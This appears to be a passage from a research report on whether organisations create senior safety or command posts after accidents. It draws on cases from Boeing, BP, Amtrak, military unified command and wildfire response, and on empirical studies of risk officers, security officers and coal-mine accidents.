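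The panel also found weaknesses in the independence of people who raised concerns. Managers who decided on pay and promotion could end up investigating safety reports from their own staff. Moving the employees who act for the FAA into Delaney's office had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but some of them still dealt with their former supervisors. Product safety accounted for only about 4% of executives' annual bonuses for 2022.

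The post may still have been useful. Nobody knows how many defects Boeing would have missed without it, and the panel praised some of the office's work, such as training employees to teach safety methods to their colleagues. Also, a post created in response to one kind of accident may be poorly placed to prevent another. Boeing created this one after a design failure and put it under the chief engineer, whereas the door plug accident was a manufacturing failure.

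Boeing's next response supports this view. Eleven days after the door plug failed, Boeing (2024) appointed a retired admiral, Kirkland Donald, to lead an outside review of quality in its airliner factories and advise the chief executive. The company already had a safety chief, Delaney, so it added a temporary adviser for the part of the business that had just failed. Quartz reported that the chief executive, Dave Calhoun, called the accident a "watershed moment" and left his job. Delaney later retired, and FlightGlobal reports that his successor, Don Ruhmann, answers to the chief executive instead of the chief engineer.

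### BP: two accidents and one reorganisation

An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured about 180 people in March 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to have a panel examine safety at its American refineries, and BP appointed one led by the former secretary of state James Baker. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had concentrated on preventing personal injuries, such as those from falls. These injuries can be rare even at a refinery with a high risk of explosion. The panel found that BP had neglected process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic leaks.

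BP had a senior safety post before its second disaster, the Deepwater Horizon explosion in April 2010. John Mogford was senior vice president for safety and operations across the group by April 2006. ISHN's *BP names new safety head* (2013), a report in a workplace safety trade magazine, says that Mark Bly had headed BP's safety functions since March 2008, two years before the explosion.

In April 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killed 11 workers and started one of the largest oil spills in history. About five months later, BP's incoming chief executive, Bob Dudley, announced a new safety and operational risk function, led by Mark Bly, who reported directly to him. It had its own experts inside BP's operating units and the authority to intervene in the units' technical work.

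The second accident therefore changed what the safety chief could do. Before 2010, the managers of each BP business controlled most of the people who did safety work there. A head of safety in London could set standards and audit compliance, but depended on those managers to apply the standards. The reorganisation gave the safety chief on-site staff who did not answer to the managers they were checking.

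Texas City did not lead to this partly because the Baker panel studied only BP's five American refineries. Its recommendations mattered for the whole company, but managers of offshore drilling could assume they applied only to refineries. BP looked hardest at refineries after an explosion at one, as the theory that people search for remedies near the symptom would predict.

The 2010 spill also threatened BP more than the Texas City explosion had. More people died at Texas City, so the death toll cannot explain why BP did more in 2010. By July of that year, BP had set aside $32 billion for the costs of the spill, many times what Texas City had cost it, and its chief executive was leaving. The spill lasted almost three months, so it stayed in the news far longer than a refinery explosion would. A company may accept a safety chief who can overrule its most profitable businesses only when those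 businesses have put its survival at risk.

BP may also have learned more from the second accident. A single explosion could be the fault of one badly run refinery, but a second disaster in a different part of the company suggested that something was wrong with BP as a whole. In the previous section's model of the chemical plant, a second accident in the same ten years would raise the estimated benefit of a safety post from $2.5 million to about $4.2 million a year, which would justify spending more on the post. In BP's case, this explanation cannot be separated from the one about cost and attention, because the second accident was also far more expensive.

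It is hard to say who demanded the reorganisation. BP announced it three weeks after publishing an internal investigation that Bly had led, and more than three months before the presidential commission on the spill reported. No regulator had ordered it by then, but BP was under intense political pressure in Washington and had to persuade the government to let it keep drilling.

The function continued after Bly retired in 2013, when Bob Fryar took over and also reported to Dudley. Fryar had previously been in charge of production, and ISHN lists his duties as including safety, government relations and looking after BP's resources. This broad job is less certain to meet the "main duty" test for a safety leadership role.

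### Amtrak: three weeks after DuPont

An Amtrak train making the first run on a new route derailed near DuPont, Washington, in December 2017, killing three people and injuring more than 60. Just over three weeks later, Amtrak named Ken Hylander as chief safety officer. A spokesperson said the post was new, according to The Drive's *Amtrak Names Aviation Industry Veteran as Chief Safety Officer*. Hylander reported directly to the chief executive, Richard Anderson, and his task was to introduce a safety management system.

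This sequence is the fastest of the three, but Amtrak seems to have created the job because of an earlier accident. In April 2016 an Amtrak train hit track equipment near Chester, Pennsylvania, and killed two maintenance workers. The NTSB presented its findings in November 2017, a month before the DuPont derailment. It found Amtrak's safety programmes deficient and recommended a safety management system. The Drive mentions that the board had "recently advised" Amtrak to introduce one, and that advice cannot have come from the DuPont investigation, which had barely begun.

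Amtrak also had a new chief executive. Anderson had joined in July 2017 after running Delta Air Lines, where Hylander had been chief safety officer. Airlines had employed such officers for years, so Anderson may have intended to appoint one at Amtrak even without an accident. Because he had worked with Hylander, he could also have recruited him quickly after the DuPont derailment. The speed of the appointment therefore does not prove that Amtrak had started looking before the derailment.

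The date Amtrak decided to create the post would settle the question, but the news report of the appointment does not include it. The length of the delay also depends on whether it is measured from the Chester accident or the DuPont accident.

| Starting point | Approximate delay until Hylander's appointment |
|---|---|
| Chester accident, April 2016 | 21 months |
| NTSB findings on Chester, November 2017 | 8 weeks |
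| DuPont derailment, December 2017 | 3 weeks |

The timing could also be a coincidence, because Amtrak had several fatal accidents in these years. Between the Philadelphia derailment, which killed eight passengers in May 2015, and Hylander's appointment, about 73% of days fell within a year after the Philadelphia, Chester or DuPont accident. A post created on a random day would therefore probably have looked like a response to one of them. But only about 7% of days fell within 23 days after one, as the appointment did. Such a coincidence is unlikely, so the DuPont derailment probably affected at least the timing.

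Most plausibly, the Chester findings and Anderson's arrival made a senior safety post likely, and the DuPont derailment made it urgent. If so, an accident still contributed to the post, whichever of the two accidents mattered more. But a researcher who recorded only the DuPont derailment and the appointment would conclude that Amtrak had no plan for a safety chief until three weeks before it had one, which is probably wrong.

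Hylander's successor, Steve Predmore, also came from aviation, where he had been JetBlue's chief safety officer for 11 years. He reported to Stephen Gardner, the chief operating and commercial officer, according to AASHTO Journal's *Amtrak Taps Predmore to be Chief Safety Officer*. This put the post one step further from Amtrak's chief executive, whereas Boeing had moved its post one step closer. Gardner was responsible for running the trains, and an executive in that position may find it harder to accept advice that would delay them.

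### What the three cases have in common

| Appointment | Earlier safety executive | Delay after the latest fatal accident | Main source of the proposal | Reporting line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, September 2019 | Vice president in the airliner division | 7 months | Committee of the board | Chief engineer and board committee |
| Boeing, January 2021 | Vice president for the whole company | 22 months | Unclear | Chief engineer, with accountability to board committee |
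| BP, September 2010 | Head of safety for the whole group | 5 months | Incoming chief executive | Chief executive |
| Amtrak, January 2018 | Unclear | 3 weeks | Probably the new chief executive, after NTSB advice | Chief executive |

All three companies had an earlier fatal accident that did not lead to the same reform. Boeing worked on its software after the first crash, BP concentrated on its refineries after Texas City, and Amtrak went 21 months after Chester without appointing a chief safety officer. One accident was evidently not enough, so anyone claiming that organisations tend to create safety posts after accidents also needs to explain which accidents lead to them. At Boeing and BP, a second disaster made it harder to blame the first on a single part or site.

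The reforms also tended to gather existing safety work under one person with a wider remit. Boeing and BP already had people responsible for safety before their accidents, but the accidents made it possible to take staff and authority away from the divisions. A study that counted only new job titles would miss this change at BP, where the same man ran safety before and after the reorganisation.

Changes of chief executive make it harder to tell whether the accidents led to these posts. Dudley and Anderson were new to their jobs when they made their appointments, and Calhoun had led Boeing for only a year when he appointed Delaney. New chief executives often reorganise a company whether or not it has had an accident. At Boeing and BP, the accidents had helped to remove the previous chief executive, so they may have led to the new posts indirectly. Anderson, however, joined Amtrak before the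 DuPont derailment.

Boeing, BP and Amtrak were chosen because they created safety posts after accidents, so they cannot show how common this is. Their cases also cannot be used to test the strict claim that organisations create such posts only after incidents, because all three had fatal accidents long before the ones described here.

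## Unified command after failures of coordination

BP's 2010 reorganisation took safety staff away from the managers of its businesses, but those managers still ran the wells and refineries. Unifying command takes away more, because generals, admirals or fire chiefs who have run their own forces have to accept someone else's orders, or at least stop planning alone. The reform often cannot go ahead without their consent.

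The problem is worst where every chief has a veto. Suppose five chiefs must decide whether to unify their commands, and each has an independent 70% chance of agreeing. A majority would agree 84% of the time, but all five would agree only 17%. Real chiefs influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but a defect that most of them recognise can still last for decades.

From 1942, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, a committee of the heads of the armed services, made decisions unanimously. *Has It Worked?* (Locher, 2001) describes an early dispute over whether to divert steel from battleships to landing craft. Admiral Leahy remarked that the vote looked like three to one. Admiral King, the head of the Navy, replied that the Joint Chiefs did not vote on anything that affected the Navy's interests.

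### Foch's appointment in 1918

Britain and France fought Germany under separate commanders for the first two and a half years of the First World War. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, then tried to put the British army under a French general, Robert Nivelle. The war cabinet approved the plan without telling Britain's two most senior generals, Douglas Haig and William Robertson, who learned of it at a conference in Calais on 26 February 1917. They threatened to resign, and Lloyd George agreed to a much weaker version.

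Griffiths (1971) writes in *Alliance at Armageddon*, a US Army officer's thesis on the alliance, that this arrangement soon failed and discredited the politicians behind it. Later in 1917 the Allies created a Supreme War Council with permanent military advisers. Griffiths thinks it could have become an efficient way to direct the Allied armies, but politicians limited its powers and the commanders in the field opposed it.

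The French general Ferdinand Foch repeatedly asked for a shared reserve of troops under a unified command. According to WWI Today, a history website, he made the case to the Allied prime ministers at a meeting that ended on 2 February 1918, and again at a conference in London from 13 to 15 March. Germany attacked six days after the London conference ended. The offensive broke through the British line, and the British and French commanders each ordered retreats to protect their own armies. These retreats threatened to separate the two armies.

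On 26 March, five days into the offensive, the two governments met at Doullens and charged Foch with coordinating their armies. At first the national commanders seemed to have lost little authority. A London newspaper reported in the days after the meeting that Foch would coordinate the armies without executive control over them, in an article preserved in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. According to the reference entry *Abbeville Conference*, he received the strategic direction of operations at Beauvais a week after Doullens, and became commander-in-chief of the Allied armies in France on 14 April.

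The Allies had therefore identified the problem and a candidate before the German attack, and the attack made the field commanders' objections harder to sustain. This is close to what Kingdon called a policy window. It is less certain how much the appointment achieved. Griffiths argues that writers have exaggerated its importance because Foch happened to be in charge when the war ended. In his account, cooperation remained haphazard to the end and depended heavily on the national commanders' personalities.

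### The California fires and the Incident Command System

Between 22 September and 4 October 1970, 17 major wildfires burned half a million acres of southern California, destroyed nearly 700 buildings and killed 16 people. *FIRESCOPE* (Chase, 1980) describes how the fire services failed to coordinate. They were willing to help one another, but no one had an up-to-date picture of the whole region, so they could not decide sensibly which fires should get scarce crews and engines. Radio channels were overloaded, and the agencies used different terms for the same things and organised their crews differently.

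Earlier fires had drawn attention to other problems. After a fire in Bel Air destroyed 484 homes in 1961, researchers called for limits on building in wild areas and for more fire-resistant houses, according to Cougar News' *California Fire Siege*. But the idea of a common command system may be older than the 1970 fires. Total Prepare's *The History of ICS* dates it to a 1968 meeting of fire chiefs, though this company web page is weaker evidence than Chase, who helped run the programme that designed the system.

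A House subcommittee responded in 1971 by recommending $900,000 for research, with an emphasis on mapping fires from the air. Researchers and fire agencies soon concluded that, besides better maps, the agencies needed a shared way to plan and use the information. The resulting programme, FIRESCOPE, brought together seven agencies: the US Forest Service, two state bodies, and the fire departments of the city of Los Angeles and three counties.

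FIRESCOPE's main product for use at the scene of a fire was the Incident Command System, a standard set of job titles, procedures and reporting lines. A fire that stays within one agency's territory has one incident commander. When a fire spreads from a national forest into Ventura County, the Forest Service and the county fire department are both legally responsible, and each appoints its own incident commander. The commanders work from a joint command post, where their staffs plan operations for the whole fire and coordinate supplies. Each commander remains in charge within their own agency's jurisdiction. Crews on loan usually stay under their own supervisors, who take direction from the agency responsible for the area where they are working.

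This is unified command in the narrower sense that emergency services use. If the two commanders disagree about which ridge to defend, neither can overrule the other. FIRESCOPE handled competition between fires similarly. A regional centre gathered information and helped senior officers allocate crews, but had no operational authority.

Even this modest loss of independence took almost a decade to arrange. The agencies formally accepted the basic concepts in 1974, but Chase writes that consensus on the details "remained an elusive goal" throughout the research. They disagreed over radio systems and data standards, and they did not receive the money to implement the design during the five-year research phase. By May 1980 all seven had adopted the common terms, structure and procedures and were introducing them. Resistance was not the only cause of the delay, since the agencies would have had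 to wait for the money even if they had agreed.

### The Goldwater-Nichols Act

The American armed forces knew about their defect for much longer. After the Second World War, President Truman wanted a single military department with a single chief of staff. The Navy and the Marine Corps feared losing missions to the other services, and Congress passed a weaker law in 1947. In 1958 President Eisenhower persuaded Congress to give the commanders of joint forces, known as unified commanders, full operational command of the troops assigned to them. According to Locher, the services never complied.

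The military services could ignore unified command because they still controlled money and careers. When General David Jones commanded American air forces in Europe, he answered to both the head of the Air Force and the unified commander there. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Campaign for Goldwater-Nichols* (2011), he recalls that the head of the Air Force had "nine times the influence" over him, because the Air Force chief supplied the people, equipment, money and rewards.

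The clearest failure came in April 1980, when the United States tried to rescue 53 hostages from Tehran. Units from different services had trained separately and first met at Desert One, a landing site in the Iranian desert. Only six of eight helicopters arrived, and one of those broke down, leaving too few to continue. As the force withdrew, a helicopter hit a transport aircraft and eight servicemen died. The senior officer present later said the site had four commanders, incompatible radios and no agreed plan. Mechanical trouble had already stopped the mission, so better coordination might not have saved it, but the confusion was hard to defend after six months of preparation.

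In February 1982 Jones, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told a congressional committee that the system was broken and that he couldn't reform it from inside. The heads of the Army and Air Force also supported reorganisation, but the heads of the Navy and Marine Corps did not. Huntington (1984), in *Defense organization and military strategy*, found the same split in the wider debate, where almost everyone except Navy admirals and Marine generals thought the department was badly organised. By the summer of 1983 all three supporters had retired, and their successors opposed reform.

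In October 1983 a bomb destroyed the Marine barracks in Beirut. Investigators found that 31 units had gone to the city without the knowledge of the unified commander responsible for them. During the invasion of Grenada the same month, some forces could not talk to each other because their radios were incompatible. The law still did not pass until three years later. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, opposed it, and John Lehman, the Navy secretary, warned of "a Prussian-style general staff".

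The Goldwater-Nichols Act became law on 1 October 1986. It made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff the principal military adviser to the president, so he no longer had to negotiate his advice with the other chiefs. It also let unified commanders choose their headquarters staff, suspend subordinates and organise their forces as they saw fit. Officers now needed experience in a joint post to become generals or admirals. This weakened the services' control over careers, the flaw that had undone the 1958 law.

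Accounts differ on how far the failures caused the reform. John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Better Way to Run a War* that Desert One and Grenada had "instigated the reforms". But in August 1982, more than a year before Grenada, the House had already passed a bill to reorganise the Joint Chiefs. Locher, who led the Senate's staff work on the act, ranks Jones's appeal as the most important cause. The second, in his view, was the partnership between senators Barry Goldwater and Sam Nunn, which began when Goldwater replaced an opponent of reform as committee chairman in 1985. The failures probably gave reformers their best evidence, and changes of personnel determined when they could use it.

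### Why the delays were so different

| Reform | Failure before it | Delay | Who could impose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foch's appointment, March 1918 | German breakthrough | 5 days | The British and French governments |
| Incident Command System, adopted by May 1980 | California fires of 1970 | Almost 10 years | No one with authority over all seven agencies |
| Goldwater-Nichols Act, October 1986 | Iran rescue, 1980; Beirut and Grenada, 1983 | 6½ years; 3 years | Congress |

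The fire services gave up the least power but took the longest to reform, so the chiefs' loss of power does not fully explain how quickly organisations reformed. Two other differences seem to matter more. Governments could appoint Foch over their generals' objections, whereas a county fire department could not give orders to the Forest Service. Also, the German army was still advancing when the Allies met at Doullens, but the fires were out and the hostage rescue mission was over long before anyone settled on a reform, so further delay did no immediate harm.

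These three cases were chosen because they ended in reform, so they can only suggest this explanation. The delays also depend on the starting date, as Amtrak's did. Foch's appointment took 13 months from the Calais conference, and Goldwater-Nichols took about forty years from Truman's first proposals. The US Army's Center of Military History (1986) identified repeated versions of the same debate during those forty years.

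### The Combined Chiefs of Staff

The United States entered the Second World War in December 1941, and within about five weeks it had agreed with Britain to create the Combined Chiefs of Staff to direct their forces. This body was made up of the senior officers of both countries. It was created at the Arcadia conference in Washington, which the Marshall Foundation's *Arcadia* (2014) dates from 22 December to 14 January. The alliance was too new to have suffered a long series of joint failures, so this looks like reform before failure.

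The people involved, however, had an earlier failure to learn from. Griffiths sees a direct link between the command systems of the two wars, partly because many leaders in the second had taken part in decisions in the first. The *Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian records that in December 1941 the department was planning a "Supreme War Council", the same name the Allies had given their council in 1917.

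Recent disasters also added to the pressure for unified command. Locher writes that public anger over Pearl Harbor led the United States to appoint unified commanders for whole theatres of war. In the Far East, Japan was advancing against American, British and Dutch forces that had no common commander. According to the National WWII Museum's *First Washington Conference*, General George Marshall, the head of the US Army, proposed on 25 December to put these forces under one commander.

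British leaders had doubts about unified command. Winston Churchill at first opposed it, as Marshall recalled in an account quoted by the International Churchill Society (2013). When the military chiefs discussed it on 27 December, Admiral Pound, the head of the Royal Navy, asked how it would affect naval matters. According to the Office of the Historian's *United States Minutes*, Marshall tried to reassure them with a draft that barred the supreme commander from moving a country's troops out of its own territory without its government's approval. Field Marshal Dill thought such limits would make command very hard. Marshall replied that even a commander who could only tell Washington what he wanted would be an improvement. Admiral Stark, for the US Navy, preferred to start with restrictions and remove them later.

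The Combined Chiefs of Staff threatened existing chiefs even less, because the chiefs were its members. The proposed supreme commander needed someone to take orders from, and Churchill's telegram to London referred only to "an appropriate joint body", according to the Office of the Historian. The new committee could fill that role without placing any of its members under another. This helps explain why Britain and America agreed so quickly, and why some people thought they had not gone far enough. A December 1942 newspaper article in Papers Past called the committee a tentative step and complained that the Allies were suffering again for a lesson they had learned 25 years earlier.

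The experience of 1918 made it easier for the American services to accept a joint body with an ally, but it did not end their rivalry with each other. They divided command of the Pacific between General MacArthur and Admiral Nimitz because neither the Army nor the Navy would accept the other's commander.

The Combined Chiefs refute the strict claim if the organisation is the new alliance, because its leaders unified its direction before it had a serious failure of its own, although it was already losing ground. They do not refute it if the organisations are the two governments, because Britain had already been through the crisis of 1918 and the United States through Pearl Harbor. Neither reading refutes the wide claim, since an earlier alliance had suffered the same kind of failure in the same kind of activity. The council that the US government created to prepare for computer faults in the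 year 2000 is a stronger candidate for reform before failure.

### The case against a single commander

Separate commands can protect an organisation from one person's mistakes. If the Calais plan had been adopted in full, the British army would have served under Nivelle just before his offensive of spring 1917, which ended in mutinies in the French army. Haig may have been defending his own position when he resisted, but as a result the Allies did not depend entirely on a general whose offensive failed.

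A powerful commander can also crowd out other opinions. Lehman complained that the 1986 act had narrowed the range of military advice that politicians receive. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the unified commander in the 1999 war against Serbia, an army general, insisted that the threat of an army task force had been decisive, although only air power fought. The magazine belongs to an air force association and is not a neutral source, but the example casts doubt on the assumption that a joint commander will set aside the outlook of his old service.

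Committees suppress dissent too. Before 1986, a paper by the Joint Chiefs' staff went through five levels of review, and each service could in effect veto it at every level. Anything a service disliked was usually removed before the defence secretary saw it. James Schlesinger, defence secretary in the 1970s, called the resulting advice "generally irrelevant, normally unread, and almost always disregarded". The 1986 law let the chairman give a clear opinion of his own. Admiral William Crowe, the first chairman with these powers, still consulted the other chiefs on anything that affected them, but could settle the matter if they disagreed.

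Separate commands provide a backup only if one can succeed when another fails, as when two armies hold different parts of a front. At Desert One, the mission needed helicopters, transport aircraft and commandos at the same place and time, so a failure by any of them could end it, and having four commanders there added no protection. Marshall argued in 1941 that a commander with good judgment and unity of command has an advantage over a brilliant one who must rely on cooperation.

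Marshall's argument is strongest for fast operations that need several forces at once, and weaker for decisions that allow time for a second opinion. It also assumes that governments choose someone with good judgment, as he acknowledged. Locher gives the 1986 act top marks for military operations but a D for the use of resources, where the services kept funding weapons designed for the Cold War. He helped write the act, so his low mark is more persuasive than his high ones.

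A single commander needs the authority to direct every unit in an operation, but an officer outside the chain of command can still have the power to stop it on safety grounds. Unified command makes such an officer more useful, because subordinates who once answered to different chiefs now all depend on the same person for their orders and, often, their careers.

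## What studies of many organisations find

The cases in the last two sections all ended in reform, so testing the tendency claim requires data on many organisations, with and without incidents. Researchers have collected data on two senior posts that resemble safety leadership roles. The chief risk officer oversees all the risks a company faces, from bad loans to lawsuits, and the chief information security officer protects its computers and data.

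Neither risk officers nor security officers exactly fit the definition of a safety leadership role. A risk officer mainly protects the company and its investors, although a failing bank also harms its customers. A security officer comes closer because stolen data can hurt customers, but outside attackers usually cause that harm. Still, companies create both posts to prevent losses, so the timing of these appointments is useful indirect evidence.

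### Debt, size and chief risk officers

Liebenberg and Hoyt (2003), in *The Determinants of Enterprise Risk Management*, searched news databases for US companies that announced a chief risk officer between 1997 and 2001. They found 33 and had full data on 26, including 15 financial and 10 energy companies. They paired each with a company of similar size in the same narrow industry that had not appointed a chief risk officer. They then estimated how various characteristics changed the odds that a company had appointed one.

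Debt was the only clear difference between companies that appointed a risk officer and those that did not. Long-term debt averaged 38% of company value in the first group and 30% in the second. Liebenberg and Hoyt estimate that companies with a debt ratio ten percentage points higher had about 78% higher odds of appointing one. They argue that lenders worry about indebted companies taking bigger risks, and that a risk officer helps to reassure them. Volatile earnings and share prices did not predict an appointment.

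With only 26 pairs, the study could easily have missed real differences. Matching companies by industry also hid any pressure that a whole industry shared, such as deregulation or new rules. Some of the companies without a risk officer may have had someone doing the job under another title. The study's main weakness as evidence on whether organisations tend to create these roles after incidents is that Liebenberg and Hoyt did not record losses or incidents.

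The debt ratio may partly reflect earlier bad results, because it measures debt against the market value of a company's shares. A company with $40 million of long-term debt and shares worth $60 million has a debt ratio of 40%. If the shares lose half their value, the ratio rises to 57%, even though the company has borrowed nothing more.

The companies often gave reasons other than past losses. The insurer St. Paul, for example, cited growth, complexity and innovation when it announced its risk officer in 2000. Liebenberg and Hoyt noticed more emphasis on accountability in several announcements after the energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001, but few of the 26 appointments they studied could have been responses to the collapse. In a 2002 survey of insurers that they cite, more than 70% of Canadian respondents named regulatory pressure and governance guidelines as reasons for managing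 all risks together, compared with less than half of American respondents.

### Following companies until they appoint someone

Pagach and Warr (2008), in *The Characteristics of Firms that Hire Chief Risk Officers*, used a larger sample and a better method. They compared 138 listed companies that announced a senior risk officer between 1992 and 2005 with the other companies in a large financial database. Their method was a hazard model, which medical researchers often use to study how long patients survive.

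A hazard model compares the companies that appoint a risk officer in a given year with those that still have none. Suppose that 1,000 companies have no risk officer at the start of a year and that 100 of them are heavily in debt. If 4 of those 100 appoint one during the year, and so do 9 of the other 900, the rates are 4% and 1%. Indebted companies are four times as likely to appoint one, so the hazard ratio is 4. The next year's comparison covers only the 987 companies still without a risk officer. The full model makes this comparison for several characteristics at once.

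This method suits the tendency claim because it uses the years when a company created no post as well as the year it created one. If researchers included a recent incident among the characteristics, its hazard ratio would measure how much more likely companies are to create a post soon after an incident. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, the ratio would be 20.

Pagach and Warr found that larger companies, more indebted companies and companies with more volatile cash flows were more likely to appoint a risk officer. Companies with a 10% higher debt ratio were 7.1% more likely to appoint one, and those with 10% more volatile cash flows were 1.0% more likely. Banks with less capital to absorb losses were also more likely to appoint one. Pagach and Warr did not include incidents in their analysis.

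Pagach and Warr found that companies were less likely to appoint a risk officer if their total market value had grown in the previous year, but that the change in share price did not predict appointments. Total market value also changes when a company issues shares or buys a competitor, and they concluded that the first result reflected changes in company size rather than poor performance.

These results changed between versions of the research. In an earlier draft, *An Empirical Investigation of the Characteristics of Firms Adopting Enterprise Risk Management*, poor share performance did predict an appointment. Merriman's *The Characteristics of Firms That Hire Chief Risk Officers* summarises the version published in 2011. In that version, debt is no longer a significant predictor for companies in general, and banks with more capital, not less, are slightly more likely to make an appointment.

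| Possible predictor | Liebenberg and Hoyt | Pagach and Warr, 2008 version | 2011 version, according to Merriman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large size | Companies matched by size | Yes | Yes |
| High debt | Yes | Yes | Not listed as significant |
| Volatile earnings or cash flow | No | Yes | Yes |
| Volatile share price or returns | No | No | Yes |
| Falling share price | Not tested | No | Not listed as significant |

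In Pagach and Warr's work, size and volatile cash flow are the most consistent predictors of whether a company appoints a risk officer. Merriman notes a common criticism of their method, that something they did not measure may explain both a company's characteristics and its decision to make the appointment. For example, a cautious board might borrow less and also appoint a risk officer sooner, which would hide some of the effect of debt.

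### Whether poor results can stand in for an incident

A fall in profits or share price can sometimes serve as a proxy for an incident. For a bank, a large trading loss is the kind of event a risk officer should prevent. Cyert and March's theory also predicts that managers will search for remedies when results fall below target, whatever the cause.

For studying safety posts, though, poor financial results are a bad substitute for accidents. Most bad years have nothing to do with accidents, since recessions, new competitors and price changes also reduce profits. Some serious accidents barely affect a large company's share price, especially if other people bear most of the losses.

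Share prices are such a loose substitute for accidents that using them can hide even a very strong effect. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 firms in the earlier example have a bad year for shareholders, and that these include 20 of the 50 firms with accidents. If accidents alone affect appointments, about 5.8% of the firms with a bad year create a post, compared with 3.4% of the rest. A bad year then appears to make a firm only 1.7 times as likely to create a post, although an accident makes it 20 times as likely. Pagach and Warr's failure to find an effect of share prices is therefore weak evidence about the effect of accidents.

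Volatility is an even weaker substitute, because a company can have volatile cash flows without having suffered a serious loss. Such companies may appoint risk officers more often because they have more to lose, rather than because of past incidents. The same may be true of large companies, but they also have more incidents and more senior posts of every kind. The studies would need a record of each company's incidents to distinguish between these explanations.

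### Security officers and data breaches

Citicorp, an American bank, hired Steve Katz, often called the first chief information security officer, after intruders broke into its computer systems in 1994. A review of research, *What do we need to know about the Chief Information Security Officer?* (2025), also dates the role to the 1990s.

Later cases seem to follow the same pattern. The retailer Target hired its first chief information security officer in 2014, after a data breach in 2013, according to CIO Dive. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had a security chief before it announced its breach in 2017, but Krebs on Security (2018) found no such officer on its earlier leadership page. Equifax then made its security chief report directly to the chief executive, so the incident raised the standing of an existing role, as at BP.

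Karanja and Rosso (2017), in *The Chief Information Security Officer*, collected every hiring of such an officer they could find in press releases from 2010 to 2014. They found 55, of which 35 were for new posts. The number rose from 4 in 2010 to 19 in 2014.

Karanja and Rosso cite Target and another retailer, Neiman Marcus, as companies that hired their first security officer after a breach. But they did not record how many of the 55 companies had been breached, and had no comparison group. They searched for announcements containing "new" or "create", which probably exaggerated the share of posts that were new.

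Hiring rose while reported breaches were also rising. Karanja and Rosso note that incidents reported by US federal agencies grew from 5,503 in 2006 to 67,168 in 2014. Companies' growing dependence on computers could explain both trends, even if no company was reacting to a breach of its own.

*The role of the chief information security officer in the management of IT security* (Karanja, 2017) examined how US companies responded to breaches between 2009 and 2015. "A number of" them reorganised their security and hired a security officer. The study selected companies by breach rather than by appointment, so its sample can include breaches that led to no post. But it leaves out companies that had no breach, so it cannot show whether breached companies were more likely than others to make these changes.

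Gao's doctoral dissertation, *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons* (2023), has a much better comparison. Gao followed 1,592 large, medium and small listed US companies from 2008 to 2020 and recorded each quarter whether each company had a security officer at vice-president level or above. On average, about 8% did. Gao compared each company with itself over time and allowed for changes that affected all companies in the same quarter.

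Gao found that companies were more likely to have a senior security officer when others in their industry had suffered data breaches. With each additional breach per ten companies in the industry, a company's chance of having such an officer was 3.4 percentage points higher. This estimate is imprecise, with a range of about 0.1 to 6.7 points calculated from its standard error. Gao also found weaker evidence that companies imitate one another. When the share of other companies in the industry with a senior security officer was ten points higher, a company's own chance of having one was 1.9 points higher.

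Gao's results suggest that some companies respond to incidents at other companies, which is compatible with the wide claim. But the model did not include a company's own breaches. Attackers often target similar companies at about the same time, so some of the apparent response to breaches elsewhere in the industry may be a response to the company's own. Gao also recorded only whether a company had a security officer at the time, so refilling a vacancy looks the same as creating a new role.

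Timing is another problem, because Gao compared breaches and officers in the same quarter. Hiring an executive can take months, so some companies may have decided to hire before the breaches happened. The published version of the essay, *Chief Information Security Officers on Top Management Teams*, opens with the claim that rising incidents have prompted many companies to promote their security officers. The dissertation's estimate does not establish this, though it may well be true.

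Companies can also respond visibly to a breach without creating a post, by replacing an executive or promising to spend money on security. Researchers writing for LSE studied 348 companies from 2008 to 2016 and linked breaches caused by faults in a company's systems to the forced departure of its chief information officer, who runs those systems. According to Karanja and Rosso, the bank J.P. Morgan responded to a breach affecting 76 million households by promising to spend $250 million on computer security.

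### What coal mines learn from deaths

The best evidence on how organisations respond to their own accidents is about later accidents rather than appointments to safety roles. Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, examined American coal mines from 1983 to 2006. The data covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents, according to a summary by BYU, Madsen's university. He estimated how earlier accidents at a mine and at other mines changed that mine's chance of a fatal accident.

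| Earlier event | Change in the chance of a fatal accident | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident at the same mine | About 85% lower | Two years, then fading to nothing by about the fifth |
| Minor accident at the same mine | 7% lower | One year |
| Fatal accident at another US mine | About 2.5–3% lower | Strongest after three or four years, then fading |

The first effect is very large. An average mine has a fatal accident about once every 250 years, and an 85% reduction would make that about once every 1,700 years while the effect lasted. Minor accidents had far less effect, although mines could have learned some of the same lessons from them with much less harm. This agrees with Dillon and Tinsley's finding that people often fail to treat near misses as warnings.

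Each accident at another mine also had a small effect, but these accidents happened much more often. The industry had about 39 fatal accidents a year, whereas most mines had none during the study. The effect of accidents elsewhere was delayed, probably because they led to stricter regulation, which takes time to introduce. Mines may therefore react to their own accidents through the people who work there, and to accidents elsewhere partly because the government requires it.

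Madsen suggested that deaths remind miners of dangers they have stopped noticing, and that the lesson fades as those miners leave. About 37% of employees in the industry left their jobs each year. If everyone were equally likely to leave, about 90% of those present at an accident would have left after five years, when the benefit had disappeared, but about 60% would already have left after two years, when it had only begun to fade. Memory probably can't fully explain this timing unless those who stayed taught the newcomers or the mine had changed its procedures.

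The study cannot show which changes made the mines safer, as Madsen acknowledged. A mine might have bought equipment, trained its workers, faced more inspections or appointed a safety manager. The study is good evidence that organisations act after a fatal accident of their own, but not that they create a senior post. If attention to safety is strongest for two years after an accident, appointments caused by the accident should usually come within that time, so two years seems a reasonable time limit for testing the tendency claim.

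### The missing comparison

| Study | Incidents recorded | Outcome | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liebenberg and Hoyt | None | Announced risk officer | Similar companies that announced none |
| Pagach and Warr | None, only changes in value | Announced risk officer | Companies that had not yet announced one |
| Karanja and Rosso | None systematically | Announced security officer | None |
| Karanja | Companies' own breaches | Response, including hiring | None |
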